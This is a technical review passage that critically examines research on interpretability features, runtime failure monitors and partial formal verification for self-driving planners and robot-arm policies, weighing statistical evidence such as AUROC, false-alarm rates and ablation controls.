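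Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, describe the problem in terms of probabilities. Let *S* be what the planner perceives, *Y* the human driver's action and *C* the context, such as the type of road. A planner that imitates people learns *P*(*Y* | *S*), the probability of an action given what is visible. What it needs is the effect of changing *S* alone:

*P*(*Y* | do(*S*)) = Σ_c *P*(*Y* | *S*, *c*) *P*(*c*).

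Suppose 20% of scenes have a red light, drivers stop only for red lights, and a car is close ahead in 80% of the red-light scenes and 20% of the others. Drivers stop in 50% of the scenes with a close car and 6% of those without. The formula gives 20% in both cases, because adding a car to a scene would not change the light. A planner that had learned to rely on the car instead of the light would often drive through a red light when no car was close ahead.

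Whether GTRS does this is unknown. Its traffic-light score on the NAVSIM benchmark is 0.9987 out of 1, so the shortcut causes few, if any, violations in those scenes. Some influence may be legitimate, since a car waiting in a queue can't cross the junction. The obvious next test would be to compare red lights with and without a car ahead, which Motzkus and Bernhard did not do.

In their other planner, iPad, removing the rear camera's image did not change the feature activations at all, and they found no measurable gradient from the planner's output to that camera. The planner therefore seems unable to respond to anything visible only behind the car, such as a vehicle approaching fast before a lane change. Running the planner with and without the rear image would also have revealed this, without an autoencoder.

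### Switching off three features

The most striking result in *Driving the Wrong Way* is an apparent repair. The circuit analysis suggested that feature 177 had a bad influence on several scoring heads, and that features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. Motzkus and Bernhard set all three to zero in every scene and scored the resulting paths on NAVSIM:

| Score (1 is best) | With autoencoder | Three features off |
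|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Without an autoencoder, the planner's overall score is 0.524. Inserting one lowers the score slightly, because the scoring heads then receive the approximate activations *Dz* instead of *x*. The ablation raised the score above 0.524 despite this loss.

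Part of the improvement over the original planner may be unrelated to these features. A larger autoencoder, with 1,024 features, scored 0.552 with nothing switched off, and one with 128 features scored only 0.418. Small inaccuracies in the copied activations can evidently move the overall score by several hundredths in either direction. The paper doesn't report the best control, which would be to switch off three other features of similar strength.

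It is also unclear whether the improvement would carry over to other scenes. The paper doesn't mention separate data for choosing the three features, so they may have been chosen on the same scenes that produced the final scores. With 256 features there are about 2.8 million sets of three, and some will improve the score on any benchmark by chance. A gain of almost 0.1 is probably too large to be entirely due to chance, but a fair estimate of the improvement would require testing on drives that weren't used to choose the features.

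The drop in progress suggests that much of the gain comes from the modified planner's preference for shorter, more cautious paths, since a car that covers less ground has fewer opportunities to hit something or leave the road. A rule that penalises long paths might have achieved something similar without any knowledge of features. The paper does not say what the three features stand for, so an engineer looking for more failures of the same kind would not know which scenes to examine.

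### A small planner's view of the road

Gagvani and colleagues built their own planner to be easy to study. It combines one front camera image, four seconds of past motion and a route command (left, straight or right) into a single list of 384 activations. It then generates 50 candidate paths from this list and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. They trained it on 250,000 samples from Waymo's public driving data.

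Grouping the features that tend to be active in the same scenes produced four groups: left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route command in 98.3% of cases, although the command was not used to form the groups. This accuracy is less impressive because the route command is one of the planner's inputs. Always answering "straight" would also be right in roughly 80% to 90% of scenes, judging by the accuracies for the three commands. The result confirms that the autoencoder preserves a known input, but it doesn't reveal anything about errors.

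A more informative experiment measured how much each input affects the features. The researchers took 9,000 images and ran each one with all three route commands and two invented histories, one of a stopped car and one of a car moving at about 6 m/s:

| Source of variation in the features | Share |
|---|---|
| Route command | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Route command and past motion combined | 16.9% |
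| Image | 14.3% |
| Image combined with either or both of the others | 18.5% |

So about two thirds of the variation has nothing to do with the image. The exact shares depend on the inputs chosen, and many of the combinations are unnatural, such as a motorway image with a stopped car. The result still supports testing scenes where the history suggests driving on and only the image shows a reason to stop.

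The researchers created some scenes like this with an image editor, which turned green lights red or added stop signs and pedestrians without changing anything else. In one example, a red light changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a clearly visible stop sign shortened the planned path only slightly. The paper lists this as a failure of the editing method, but it could equally be a failure of the planner. If the edited image is realistic, it is a counterexample to the rule that the car must stop at stop signs, and may be more useful to a tester than the successful edits.

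Gagvani and colleagues also directly amplified each feature that responded to such an edit and measured the change in braking. If a red light strengthens a feature that helps cause braking, amplifying that feature should make the car brake harder. The direction of a feature's response to the edit matched the direction of its effect on braking in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the response and the effect was 0.172, so the response accounts for about 3% of the variation in the effect.

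Individual features can have much clearer effects. Amplifying feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes where it is naturally strongest, although the researchers picked it as the best of 340 features. They also compared how each of 270 features correlates with the path's curvature in ordinary scenes with how amplifying it changes the curvature. The directions matched for only 40% of the features, so a label such as "active in bends" is a poor guide to how a feature affects steering.

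Finally, the researchers used the features to correct the planner's choice of path. A small added network reduced the average path error by 3.44% with the features, 2.74% with the raw activations, and 2.86% with a new encoder trained from scratch. The planner's average error is 1.40 m, so using the features instead of the raw activations reduces it by about 1 cm more. All of these tests were open loop, so they don't show whether the correction would prevent any accidents.

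### Removing one object at a time

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, looked for suspicious dependences in Alpamayo 1, the vision-language-action model with about 10 billion weights. They used objects instead of learned features. From 210 front-camera images, an image editor removed one detected object at a time and filled the gap with a plausible background. This produced 3,062 pairs of images. Alpamayo generates several random paths for each image, so they compared the average paths:

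deviation = average over time of ‖average position after removal − average position before‖.

They ran everything with three random seeds. These are the results for the main kinds of object:

| Object removed | Number | Average deviation | Deviation at the end of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 m | 1.889 m |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 m | 1.454 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 m | 1.419 m |
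| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 m | 1.399 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 m | 1.318 m |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 m | 1.022 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 m | 0.984 m |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 m | 0.759 m |

Some of these results make sense. Buses are large, and removing a red light moved the path by 0.758 m on average, compared with 0.229 m for a green one. Other results look like errors. In one scene, a tennis racket had more influence than any other object. In others, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path, and a ball-shaped fixture at the roadside ranked above a person crossing the road.

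Panda and colleagues consider such cases typical. Their main evidence is that for 49.3% of objects, removing the object brought Alpamayo's best path closer to the human driver's. But the figure would be about 50% if removing objects had only random effects, so this is hardly evidence that the model relies on the wrong objects.

The rankings were unstable. Only 39.7% of the objects ranked among the three most influential in their scene stayed in the top three across seeds. With about 15 objects per scene, an object would stay there in a second run by chance at least a fifth of the time. The rankings therefore contain some information, but not enough to trust a single case like the tennis racket.

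Running the unedited image again with other seeds, as a control, would show how far the average path moves when nothing has changed. The paper reports no such baseline, and the 0.284 m for umbrellas suggests that it might be large. Larger objects also tended to have more influence, but removing them changes more of the image, so some of the effect could come from the editing. Replacing a similar-sized piece of background would show how much.

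The test conditions were also unusual for the model, because the researchers gave it a single still image and blanked out the other cameras. A fixture that changes the plan under these conditions may have no effect in normal driving.

### Following the change through Alpamayo

Panda and colleagues used the same image pairs to trace where in the model removing an object makes a difference. Alpamayo has a vision encoder with 27 blocks, a language model with 36 layers, and another 36 layers that generate the path. At each layer, they compared the activations for the original and edited images using one minus the cosine similarity, which is 0 if the two activation vectors point in the same direction.

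Changes in the vision encoder were tiny and looked the same for every kind of object. In the language model, there was almost no change until about layer 15, after which the changes varied by kind of object. At the positions of the removed object, the difference reached about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks by the last layer, but stayed near zero for cars and bicycles. Removing a bus also changed the activations for the surrounding parts of the image.

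At the last position before the path generator, the difference peaked between layers 20 and 25 and then shrank to a median of 0.0002. The path generator amplified the remaining difference by an average of 115 to 180 times, depending on the kind of object. These ratios are hard to interpret, because dividing by a number close to zero gives a large result even if the output barely changes.

The researchers also sorted the cases by whether the change at this last position and the change in the path's accuracy were above or below their medians. Both changes were above in 33.0% of cases and both were below in 33.1%. Only the internal change was above its median in 16.9%, and only the accuracy change was in another 16.9%. The researchers conclude from the last group that some objects influence the path by a route that bypasses this position. This is possible, but random variation between generated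 paths would also produce such a group. Splitting two measurements at their medians always creates four groups, with 25% of cases in each if the measurements are unrelated.

Another test translated the activations into the words that the language model would output at that point. Removing an object changed the probability of its name by only about 0.00001, and removing a bus made "bus" slightly more likely. So an engineer can't check whether Alpamayo has noticed an object by looking for its name in the translated activations.

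### Which objects should not matter?

A pedestrian who has already crossed seems irrelevant, but calling a dependence misleading requires a rule for what ought to matter. Guo and colleagues use geometry. Their method, CADET, gives each detected object a plausibility between 0 and 1, based mainly on whether it is in the car's way and how soon the two could collide. It then switches off the object's activations inside the planner, measures how much the plan changes, and computes roughly

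suspicion = influence × (1 − plausibility).

They first tried this on an artificial planner that they had programmed to brake for mailboxes. A mailbox had an average influence of 0.84 and a plausibility of 0.06, so its suspicion was about 0.79. A car in the way had an influence of 0.76 and a plausibility of 0.78, so its suspicion was only about 0.17. CADET also never flags an object whose plausibility is 0.6 or more. It found the planted shortcuts with an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.50 for a method that used only influence. The task suited CADET because nearly all of the planted shortcuts involved objects away from the car's path.

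The researchers then applied CADET to SparseDrive, a real planner with 86 million weights, on 81 recorded frames. On average, a relevant object had 9.5 times as much influence as an irrelevant one. But the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as an average relevant object (0.046). Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the planner occasionally relies heavily on the wrong objects.

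The comparison exaggerates the problem because it sets a maximum against an average. Each frame had about 50 objects, most of them irrelevant, and the largest of several dozen values will be far above their average even if the differences are mostly noise. It would be fairer to compare the most influential irrelevant object with the most influential relevant one in the same frame.

Judging relevance by geometry can also give the wrong answer. A careful driver slows down for a van parked beside the lane, even though it isn't in the way, because a child could step out from behind it. CADET would count slowing for the van as a shortcut.

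Switching off the flagged objects made SparseDrive's open-loop results worse. The average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.89 to 0.96 m, and the collision rate rose from 0 to 0.08%. The researchers argue that these measures can't detect shortcuts. This is plausible, because a shortcut that holds in the recordings also helps predict what the human driver did. If so, only closed-loop tests, or scenes where the correlation is broken, can show whether the flagged objects cause failures. The researchers leave closed-loop tests to future work.

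### Starting from a crash

Feature 58, the weak influence of the image on the small planner, and the roadside fixture are reasons to test particular scenes. But none of these three studies describes a set of inputs on which a planner fails, or measures how often it fails there. Tao and colleagues instead started from known failures and searched for features that might explain them.

The researchers selected 16 simulated crashes from two planners, SimWAM and DriveLaW-Act. In each case, the planned four-second path hit another vehicle in a recorded scene where the human driver's path had not. They then searched for changes to car- or road-related features that would avoid the crash. For 11 of the 16 cases, they found a change that prevented an at-fault collision in all three runs with different random noise. In six of these, the new path also passed every other check, such as staying on the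 road and not braking too harshly.

In the best-documented case, SimWAM drove into a box truck. When the researchers changed a feature that responds to the backs of cars, the planner approached the truck about half a second later than before and avoided it. Three random changes within the same feature did not prevent the crash, so the direction of the change mattered. The researchers suggest that information about the vehicle had too little influence on the original plan.

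The direction may instead make the car brake regardless of the truck, which would have prevented the crash without explaining why it happened. The researchers had chosen it on another scene because it slowed the car, and it also worked when they applied it to parts of the image away from the truck. The change was about ten times as large as the layer's original activations.

The search also used the same 16 scenes as the results, and the repeat runs changed only the random noise. The search could try several changes to each of hundreds of features, so finding one that avoids a particular crash is not very surprising.

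The truck case suggests a test that could find new failures. Across 122 other scenes, the feature for the backs of cars was usually stronger when vehicles covered more of the lane ahead. A tester could search recordings for scenes where the lane is blocked but the feature is weak, and run SimWAM on those. If SimWAM crashed more often in these scenes than in other scenes with a blocked lane, the feature would have helped locate part of a failure region. Tao and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether their changes to features also prevent crashes in unseen scenes.

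## Can internal signals predict failure on new inputs?

A second program, called a runtime monitor, can read a planner's activations while the car is driving and warn when the planner seems about to fail. It evaluates each input only once the car has encountered it, which is a different task from describing beforehand which inputs will lead to a failure.

Most monitors compute a risk score *r*(*x*) and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold *t*. The inputs that trigger the alarm form the set { *x* : *r*(*x*) > *t* }, which for a perfect monitor would equal the failure region *F*. But *r* usually comes from another trained model, so engineers can't directly determine which scenes the set contains. They have to run the monitor on each scene, and in traffic they learn of a failure only seconds before it happens.

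### Missed failures, false alarms and notice

Recall is the share of failures that an alarm precedes. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe moments that set off an alarm, and the notice is the time between the alarm and the failure. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. Many papers therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failing case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

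A monitor can do very well on these measures even if nearly all its alarms are false. Suppose a monitor judges every three-second stretch of driving, catches 99% of failures, and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of safe stretches. If the planner fails once in 1,000 hours, which is 1.2 million stretches, the monitor raises about 1,200 false alarms and one real one. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below one in a million. Experiments rarely show this problem because researchers usually test monitors where failures are common.

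### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The earliest monitors flagged inputs unlike the training data. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) records which neurons near the output are on or off for every training input the network classified correctly. In the car, the monitor gives a warning when an input produces an unrecorded pattern. A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, so many harmless inputs will produce a new one. The monitor therefore also accepts patterns that differ from a recorded one in only a few neurons.

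Choosing how many differences to accept is hard. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) calls even a 1% false-alarm rate unacceptable for automated driving. At ten images per second, that would be six false alarms a minute. The paper builds the list so that slight disturbances of the training inputs do not set off a warning. A network can also be wrong about an input that looks familiar. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that the methods it presents mostly do not address this problem or specify which layer to watch.

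SelfOracle is designed to detect unfamiliar images without reading the driving network. An autoencoder trained on images from normal driving compresses and rebuilds each camera image. The average squared difference between the original and rebuilt images tends to be small for familiar scenes and large for unfamiliar ones. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) tested SelfOracle on three steering networks in a simulator, adding rain, snow, fog and darkness that were absent from the training data. They counted an alarm only if it came at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

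The best version of the monitor caught 405 of 526 failures, or 77%. It also raised 1,027 false alarms, so only 28% of its alarms were correct, compared with the roughly 6% of all tested stretches that were followed by a failure. In the weather it was trained on, it gave false alarms in 4.6% of stretches, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 1%. A stricter threshold reduced this to 0.2%, but the monitor caught only 56% of the failures at that setting.

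SelfOracle predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead as four. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that the test drives contained unusual features nearly all the time. The monitor may therefore have responded to bad weather rather than to signs of a particular failure. Detecting bad weather is still useful, but a safety driver cannot use it to decide when to take over.

ThirdEye, a later method, computes a risk score from an attention map, which marks the pixels that most influenced the steering. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ThirdEye and SelfOracle with two ways of measuring a network's uncertainty. One runs the network several times with different neurons switched off at random, and the other runs several separately trained networks. In both, a wide spread of steering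 commands counts as a warning. On more than 250 simulated failures, the uncertainty methods detected 6% to 15% more failures than ThirdEye and SelfOracle. The separately trained networks caught most failures without any false alarms, but the car has to run all of them at once.

### Learning from past failures

A monitor can also learn from examples of failure. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, trained one on the activations of three end-to-end planners, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD. These planners keep separate lists of activations for other road users, for the car itself and for the map. The monitor learns one direction for each kind of list and uses it to give every item a score *ℓ*. It combines the *N* scores as

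*g* = log[(e^(*ℓ*₁) + … + e^(*ℓ*_N)) / *N*]

and converts *g* to a risk between 0 and 1. If three items score 0 and one scores 4, their average is only 1, but *g* is about 2.7. One dangerous car can therefore raise the alarm even if everything else in the scene looks harmless.

The researchers ran each planner on 220 simulated routes, using 132 to train the monitor, 44 to tune it and 44 to test it. The monitor had to predict collisions, traffic-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route up to two seconds ahead. Its AUROC was 0.833 for DriveTransformer, 0.868 for UniAD and 0.853 for VAD. A simple alternative, which measures how much the planned path and the controls have been changing, scored 0.715, 0.751 and 0.810, respectively.

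The new monitor caught 50% of DriveTransformer's failures and 73% of UniAD's, with thresholds that gave false alarms in up to 5% of safe frames. It warned of the failures it caught about 1.4 and 1.6 seconds ahead on average, respectively. A car braking at 8 m/s² can stop from 43 km/h in 1.5 seconds. But at 20 frames per second, a 5% false-alarm rate means an average of one false-alarm frame per second, although these frames probably come in clusters.

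Liang and colleagues chose those thresholds on the test routes themselves, which engineers can't do for future drives. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the new monitor still ranked first for UniAD and VAD, but it caught only 44% of DriveTransformer's failures. The simple alternative caught 60%, with fewer false alarms. On 220 new routes, again with fixed thresholds, the new monitor caught 69% to 72% of each planner's failures, with false-alarm rates between 2.7% and 6.4%. So the learned directions carry over to new routes, at least in the same simulator and for the same kinds of failure.

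### Does a monitor need the activations?

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether activations add anything to what is visible from outside. They trained one monitor on 512 activations from VAD's planning layer and another on 24 ordinary numbers: the car's state, the route command and the planned path. A third monitor received both. These are the AUROCs on recorded drives for several definitions of failure:

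| Failure | Activations | State, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path over 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Over 1 m to the side after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading wrong by more than 10 degrees | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Touching the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

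Adding the activations to the 24 numbers never gave a statistically clear improvement. This weakens Liang and colleagues' case for internal signals, because they did not compare their monitor with one trained on all of this outside information. For DriveTransformer, a simple monitor trained on changes in the path and controls had an average warning time within 0.014 seconds of theirs, counting missed failures as zero.

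The activations may still contain useful information that these small monitors missed. VAD computes its path from them, so they contain at least the information that determines the path. A larger monitor or more training data might extract more.

Even the high scores in the table partly reflect how often errors occur in different situations. Heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor that uses only the route command reaches an AUROC of 0.795. When Advani and colleagues looked only at sharply curved paths, all the monitors were close to chance at predicting heading errors. The monitors had mostly learned to recognize difficult situations, and could hardly distinguish turns with heading errors from turns without them.

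Two monitors that measured how unusual VAD's image activations were predicted its failures at or barely above chance, with AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.526, although a similar method worked moderately well on a network that draws lane maps. This result is compatible with SelfOracle's success because the simulated cars failed in weather that their training data lacked, whereas VAD apparently makes many of its mistakes in scenes that resemble its training data.

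### CW-Net: showing the driver a reason

CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) displays reasons to the safety driver, who can't tell from a risk score what is wrong. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the study in 2026.

CW-Net is a small network placed in the middle of an existing planner. The first part of the planner summarises the scene, and CW-Net turns this summary into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist" (MIT, *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*). The last part of the planner must use these scores to choose a path. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving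 Car* that the resulting planner's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%.

The team installed CW-Net in a robotaxi made by Motional, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. They used an older experimental planner with known weaknesses. According to Tomov, they collected data on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas.

In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display indicated that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there.

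In another test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, which gave the driver reason to trust it. But the display showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist, so the driver became more careful. Later analysis confirmed that this caution was justified, because the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision and a separate emergency system had done the braking. This is the clearest case in these studies of an explanation revealing a failure that an ordinary test would have recorded as a safe stop.

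### Were the explanations causally faithful?

An explanation is causally faithful if the stated reason produced the decision. CW-Net's main guarantee comes from its design, because the last part of the planner acts only on the concept scores. If the car stops, some combination of those scores made the planner stop it, unless another system intervened, as one did with the cyclist.

This guarantee covers the scores but not the accuracy of their names. A score labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" might respond to a particular wall or a patch of shade and still cause the stop. According to MIT, the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, but in the cone test it indicated a stopped vehicle where there was none. Removing the cone was a causal test that ruled out the driver's explanation, but it did not show what the planner had misclassified as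 a vehicle.

The researchers also tested the explanations in a larger online simulation study, using driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. Participants without special training predicted how the car would behave, and MIT reports that the explanations significantly improved their predictions. A statistically significant improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be small in practice. The study measured people's predictions, not whether they could react in time to prevent a crash in a real car.

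### Failure features in robot arms

Researchers have made more progress linking named features to failures in robot arms than in cars. The arms run vision-language-action models like those in recent driving research, but they work at a table without traffic, and most of the experiments are simulations in which the robot can try the same task hundreds of times.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* presents MIND, a monitor that uses only features whose names hold up on new recordings. For each feature, MIND records whether it is on, how often it has been on recently and how often it switches. A weighted sum of these numbers gives the risk score, so the monitor can also list the features that contributed most to an alarm. The baseline is a monitor trained on the full list of activations. The table shows each monitor's AUROC, with the share of successful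 attempts that set off a false alarm in brackets:

| Model and tasks | Named features | All activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, arranging objects by position | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, different objects | 0.89 (5%) | 0.91 (7%) |
| OpenVLA, different goals | 0.92 (5%) | 0.92 (7%) |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 (3%) | 0.988 (6%) |
| π0.5 on a real arm, pot and lid | 0.70 (13%) | 0.74 (13%) |
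| π0.5 on a real arm, stacking cups | 0.60 (0%) | 0.61 (13%) |

In simulation, the named features predicted failure about as well as the full activations, which is encouraging because the features also offer an explanation. The real-arm results are too uncertain to distinguish from guessing, partly because the operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds.

These scores mostly measure detection rather than prediction. For π0.5 in simulation, the typical alarm came 10 steps after the attempt started to go wrong, compared with 25 steps for the baseline. The written diagnoses were less reliable than the alarms. For OpenVLA, they named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases.

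Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured whether an alarm comes early enough to help. They restored saved moments from failed attempts in the simulator and let the robot continue several times from each. The point of no return is the moment after which at most about a tenth of these continuations succeed. Before that point, a detector using sparse features had an AUROC of 0.71 and one using raw activations 0.65, a difference well within the uncertainty. Catching failures in time was expensive:

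| Alarm threshold | False alarms among successful attempts | Failures caught before the point of no return | Typical notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Feature 480 looked like a general sign of failure. Of the 30 attempts in which it was strongest, 29 failed, and they came from four tasks. The feature tends to be active when the arm hovers almost motionless near an object. Since an attempt counts as a failure if it runs out of time, the feature may indicate that the robot is already stuck rather than why it got stuck.

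Differences between tasks could also explain some of the detector's success. OpenVLA succeeded in 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, but in 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy. A detector could therefore do better than chance just by recognising moka pots. Comparing successful and failed attempts within each task would remove this advantage.

### Do explanations lose the rare cases?

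AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability is poorly suited to safety. The weights of an advanced model can fill terabytes, but a person can only work with an explanation about a paragraph long. An explanation that short keeps the main patterns and drops the unusual cases, where the risks often arise. The essay quotes the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people asked to explain something look for general patterns, so explanation "may be detrimental in domains where exceptions are common".

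One reply is that an engineer can predict many rare failures from one wrong general rule. If GTRS, for example, does rely on a car ahead to recognise a red light, it is likely to fail at red lights on empty roads, even if it rarely encounters them. Instead of listing these cases individually, the engineer can compare the rule the planner follows with the rule it should follow and look for scenes where the two disagree.

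The cyclist test supports this reply. The single general statement that the planner ignored the cyclist implied danger in every encounter where the emergency system might brake too late, and later analysis confirmed this. The cone test gives weaker support, because "Approaching stopped vehicle" helped explain the stops at that spot, but an engineer can't use it to predict where else the planner will react to a vehicle that isn't there.

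*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) replaced OpenVLA's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The reconstruction preserved 99.9% of the variance, yet the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero. Either the missing 0.1% contained something the robot needed, or small errors accumulated until it stalled. In both cases, a reconstruction can preserve nearly all the variance and still lose what determines success. The same replacement barely affected π0.5, so the loss depends on the model.

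Advani and colleagues' results on sharp turns are consistent with this. Their monitors had learned that turns are risky, but could not identify which turns would go wrong. The reply therefore answers the essay's objection only for failures that share a mistaken rule. To find out whether most of a planner's failures are of this kind, engineers could list the mistaken rules they suspect it follows before a test programme, then count how many of the later failures those rules predicted.

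## Can interpretability make verification easier?

Verifying a camera-based controller is hard partly because nobody can describe the relevant images exactly. But a network that steers well through right-hand bends must represent them internally, perhaps in a layer of only a few hundred neurons. If engineers can find that representation, they can write a specification in terms of the layer's activations and verify only the layers after it. SEVIN takes a similar approach using the latent code of a separate autoencoder, whereas the methods below use the network's own layers.

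### Verifying only the last layers

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) proposed such a method and tried it on a network Audi had developed as a backup for a conventional driving system. The network takes camera images and outputs the next waypoint and the car's orientation. One specification was that the network must never suggest steering far left when the road bends right.

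Write the network as *f*(*x*) = *g*(*e*(*x*)), where *e* is every layer up to a chosen late layer and *g* is the few layers after it. The method has four steps:

1. People label training images by whether the road bends right. A small network *h*, the detector, learns to reproduce these labels from the activations *e*(*x*).
2. The engineers run the training images through the network and build an enclosure *S* around all the resulting activations. The simplest enclosure is a box, which records each neuron's lowest and highest value.
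3. A verifier searches *S* for activations *a* for which *h*(*a*) reports a right-hand bend and *g*(*a*) steers far left. If there are none, the specification holds for every image that the detector recognises as a right-hand bend and whose activations lie in *S*.
4. In the car, a monitor checks whether each image's activations lie in *S* and gives a warning if they don't.

The verifier never analyses *e*, which contains most of the neurons. In Audi's network, *g* had only ReLUs and batch normalisation, which is linear after training, so Cheng and colleagues could use an exact solver.

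Bound propagation from every possible value of every pixel could also have produced *S*, which would make the monitor unnecessary. But this range of inputs includes images without any texture, and experts reject such counterexamples because no camera would record them.

### What the proof covers

Suppose a network has two neurons in its late layer, with activations *a*₁ and *a*₂. It outputs *u* = 2*a*₁ − *a*₂, where a positive *u* steers right. The detector reports a right-hand bend if *a*₁ is at least 0.5. On the training images, *a*₁ ranged from 0 to 1.5 and *a*₂ from 0 to 1.2.

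The lowest output in this box for a detected bend is 2 × 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the verifier can prove that the car never steers further left than −0.2, but not that it steers right. The box is too loose because it allows a low *a*₁ together with a high *a*₂ even if no training image produced both. Suppose the engineers also recorded that *a*₂ never exceeded *a*₁ by more than 0.1. Then *u* = *a*₁ + (*a*₁ − *a*₂) is at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the verifier can prove that the car steers right. Cheng and colleagues had the same problem with boxes and sometimes added bounds on the differences between neighbouring neurons.

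The argument can break in two ways:

- **The detector misses a bend.** A wet right-hand bend produces *a*₁ = 0 and *a*₂ = 0.1. The output is −0.1, so the car steers left. The proof doesn't cover this image because the detector reports no bend, and the monitor gives no warning because both activations are in the usual range.
- **The activations leave the enclosure.** Snow produces *a*₁ = 0.6 and *a*₂ = 1.5. The detector recognises the bend, but the output is −0.3. The monitor gives a warning, though only once the car has reached the bend.

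A detector that reports bends on straight roads makes the proof harder because the verifier has to cover extra cases, but it does not invalidate the proof.

Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the detector misses it. They state the guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network behaves safely on any training images the detector misses. This number can mislead because γ is a share of all images. If 5% of images show right-hand bends and the detector misses a tenth of those, γ is 0.5%. The guarantee is stated with 99.5% probability, even though it leaves out one right-hand bend in ten.

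The monitor needs a lot of data to be usable. By the reasoning behind conformal prediction, with 1,000 training images and 512 independent neurons, about 40% of ordinary images would exceed at least one neuron's recorded maximum and trigger a false warning. With 100,000 training images, the rate falls to 0.5%, but at ten images per second that is still one false warning every 20 seconds. Real activations tend to rise and fall together, so the true rates would be lower. Widening the enclosure also reduces false warnings, but it weakens the proof.

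### Results on Audi's network

The activations came from images of one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and different lanes. With this enclosure, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight in that case, which would be a more likely mistake. They suspect the network itself is the reason the proof failed.

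Another specification concerned traffic in the adjacent lanes, but its detector did little better than chance. The researchers think this is because late layers discard information the output doesn't need. If the late layer contains no information about a car alongside, the output cannot depend on that car. A specification that requires different behaviour when a car is alongside must then fail on some images, so a failed detector can be a reason to test for such failures. An earlier layer might still contain the information, but starting there would leave more of the network to verify.

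### Rules inferred from activations

Cheng and colleagues chose the condition first and trained a detector for it. A program can also search the activations for conditions that imply a given output. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced rules of the form

σ(*e*(*x*)) ⇒ *P*(*f*(*x*)),

where σ is a pattern of neurons that are on or off and *P* is a property of the output. The two-neuron steering network from earlier, *u* = 1 − ReLU(*x* + 1) + 3·ReLU(*x* − 0.6), has an obvious one. If the second neuron is off, *u* = −*x*, so the car steers left as it should. This rule covers offsets from 0.2 to 0.6 m, half of the input set. Later versions of the method also allow thresholds. "The second activation is at most 0.3" implies *u* ≤ 0 and covers every offset up to 0.9 m, which is exactly the set of inputs on which the network is safe.

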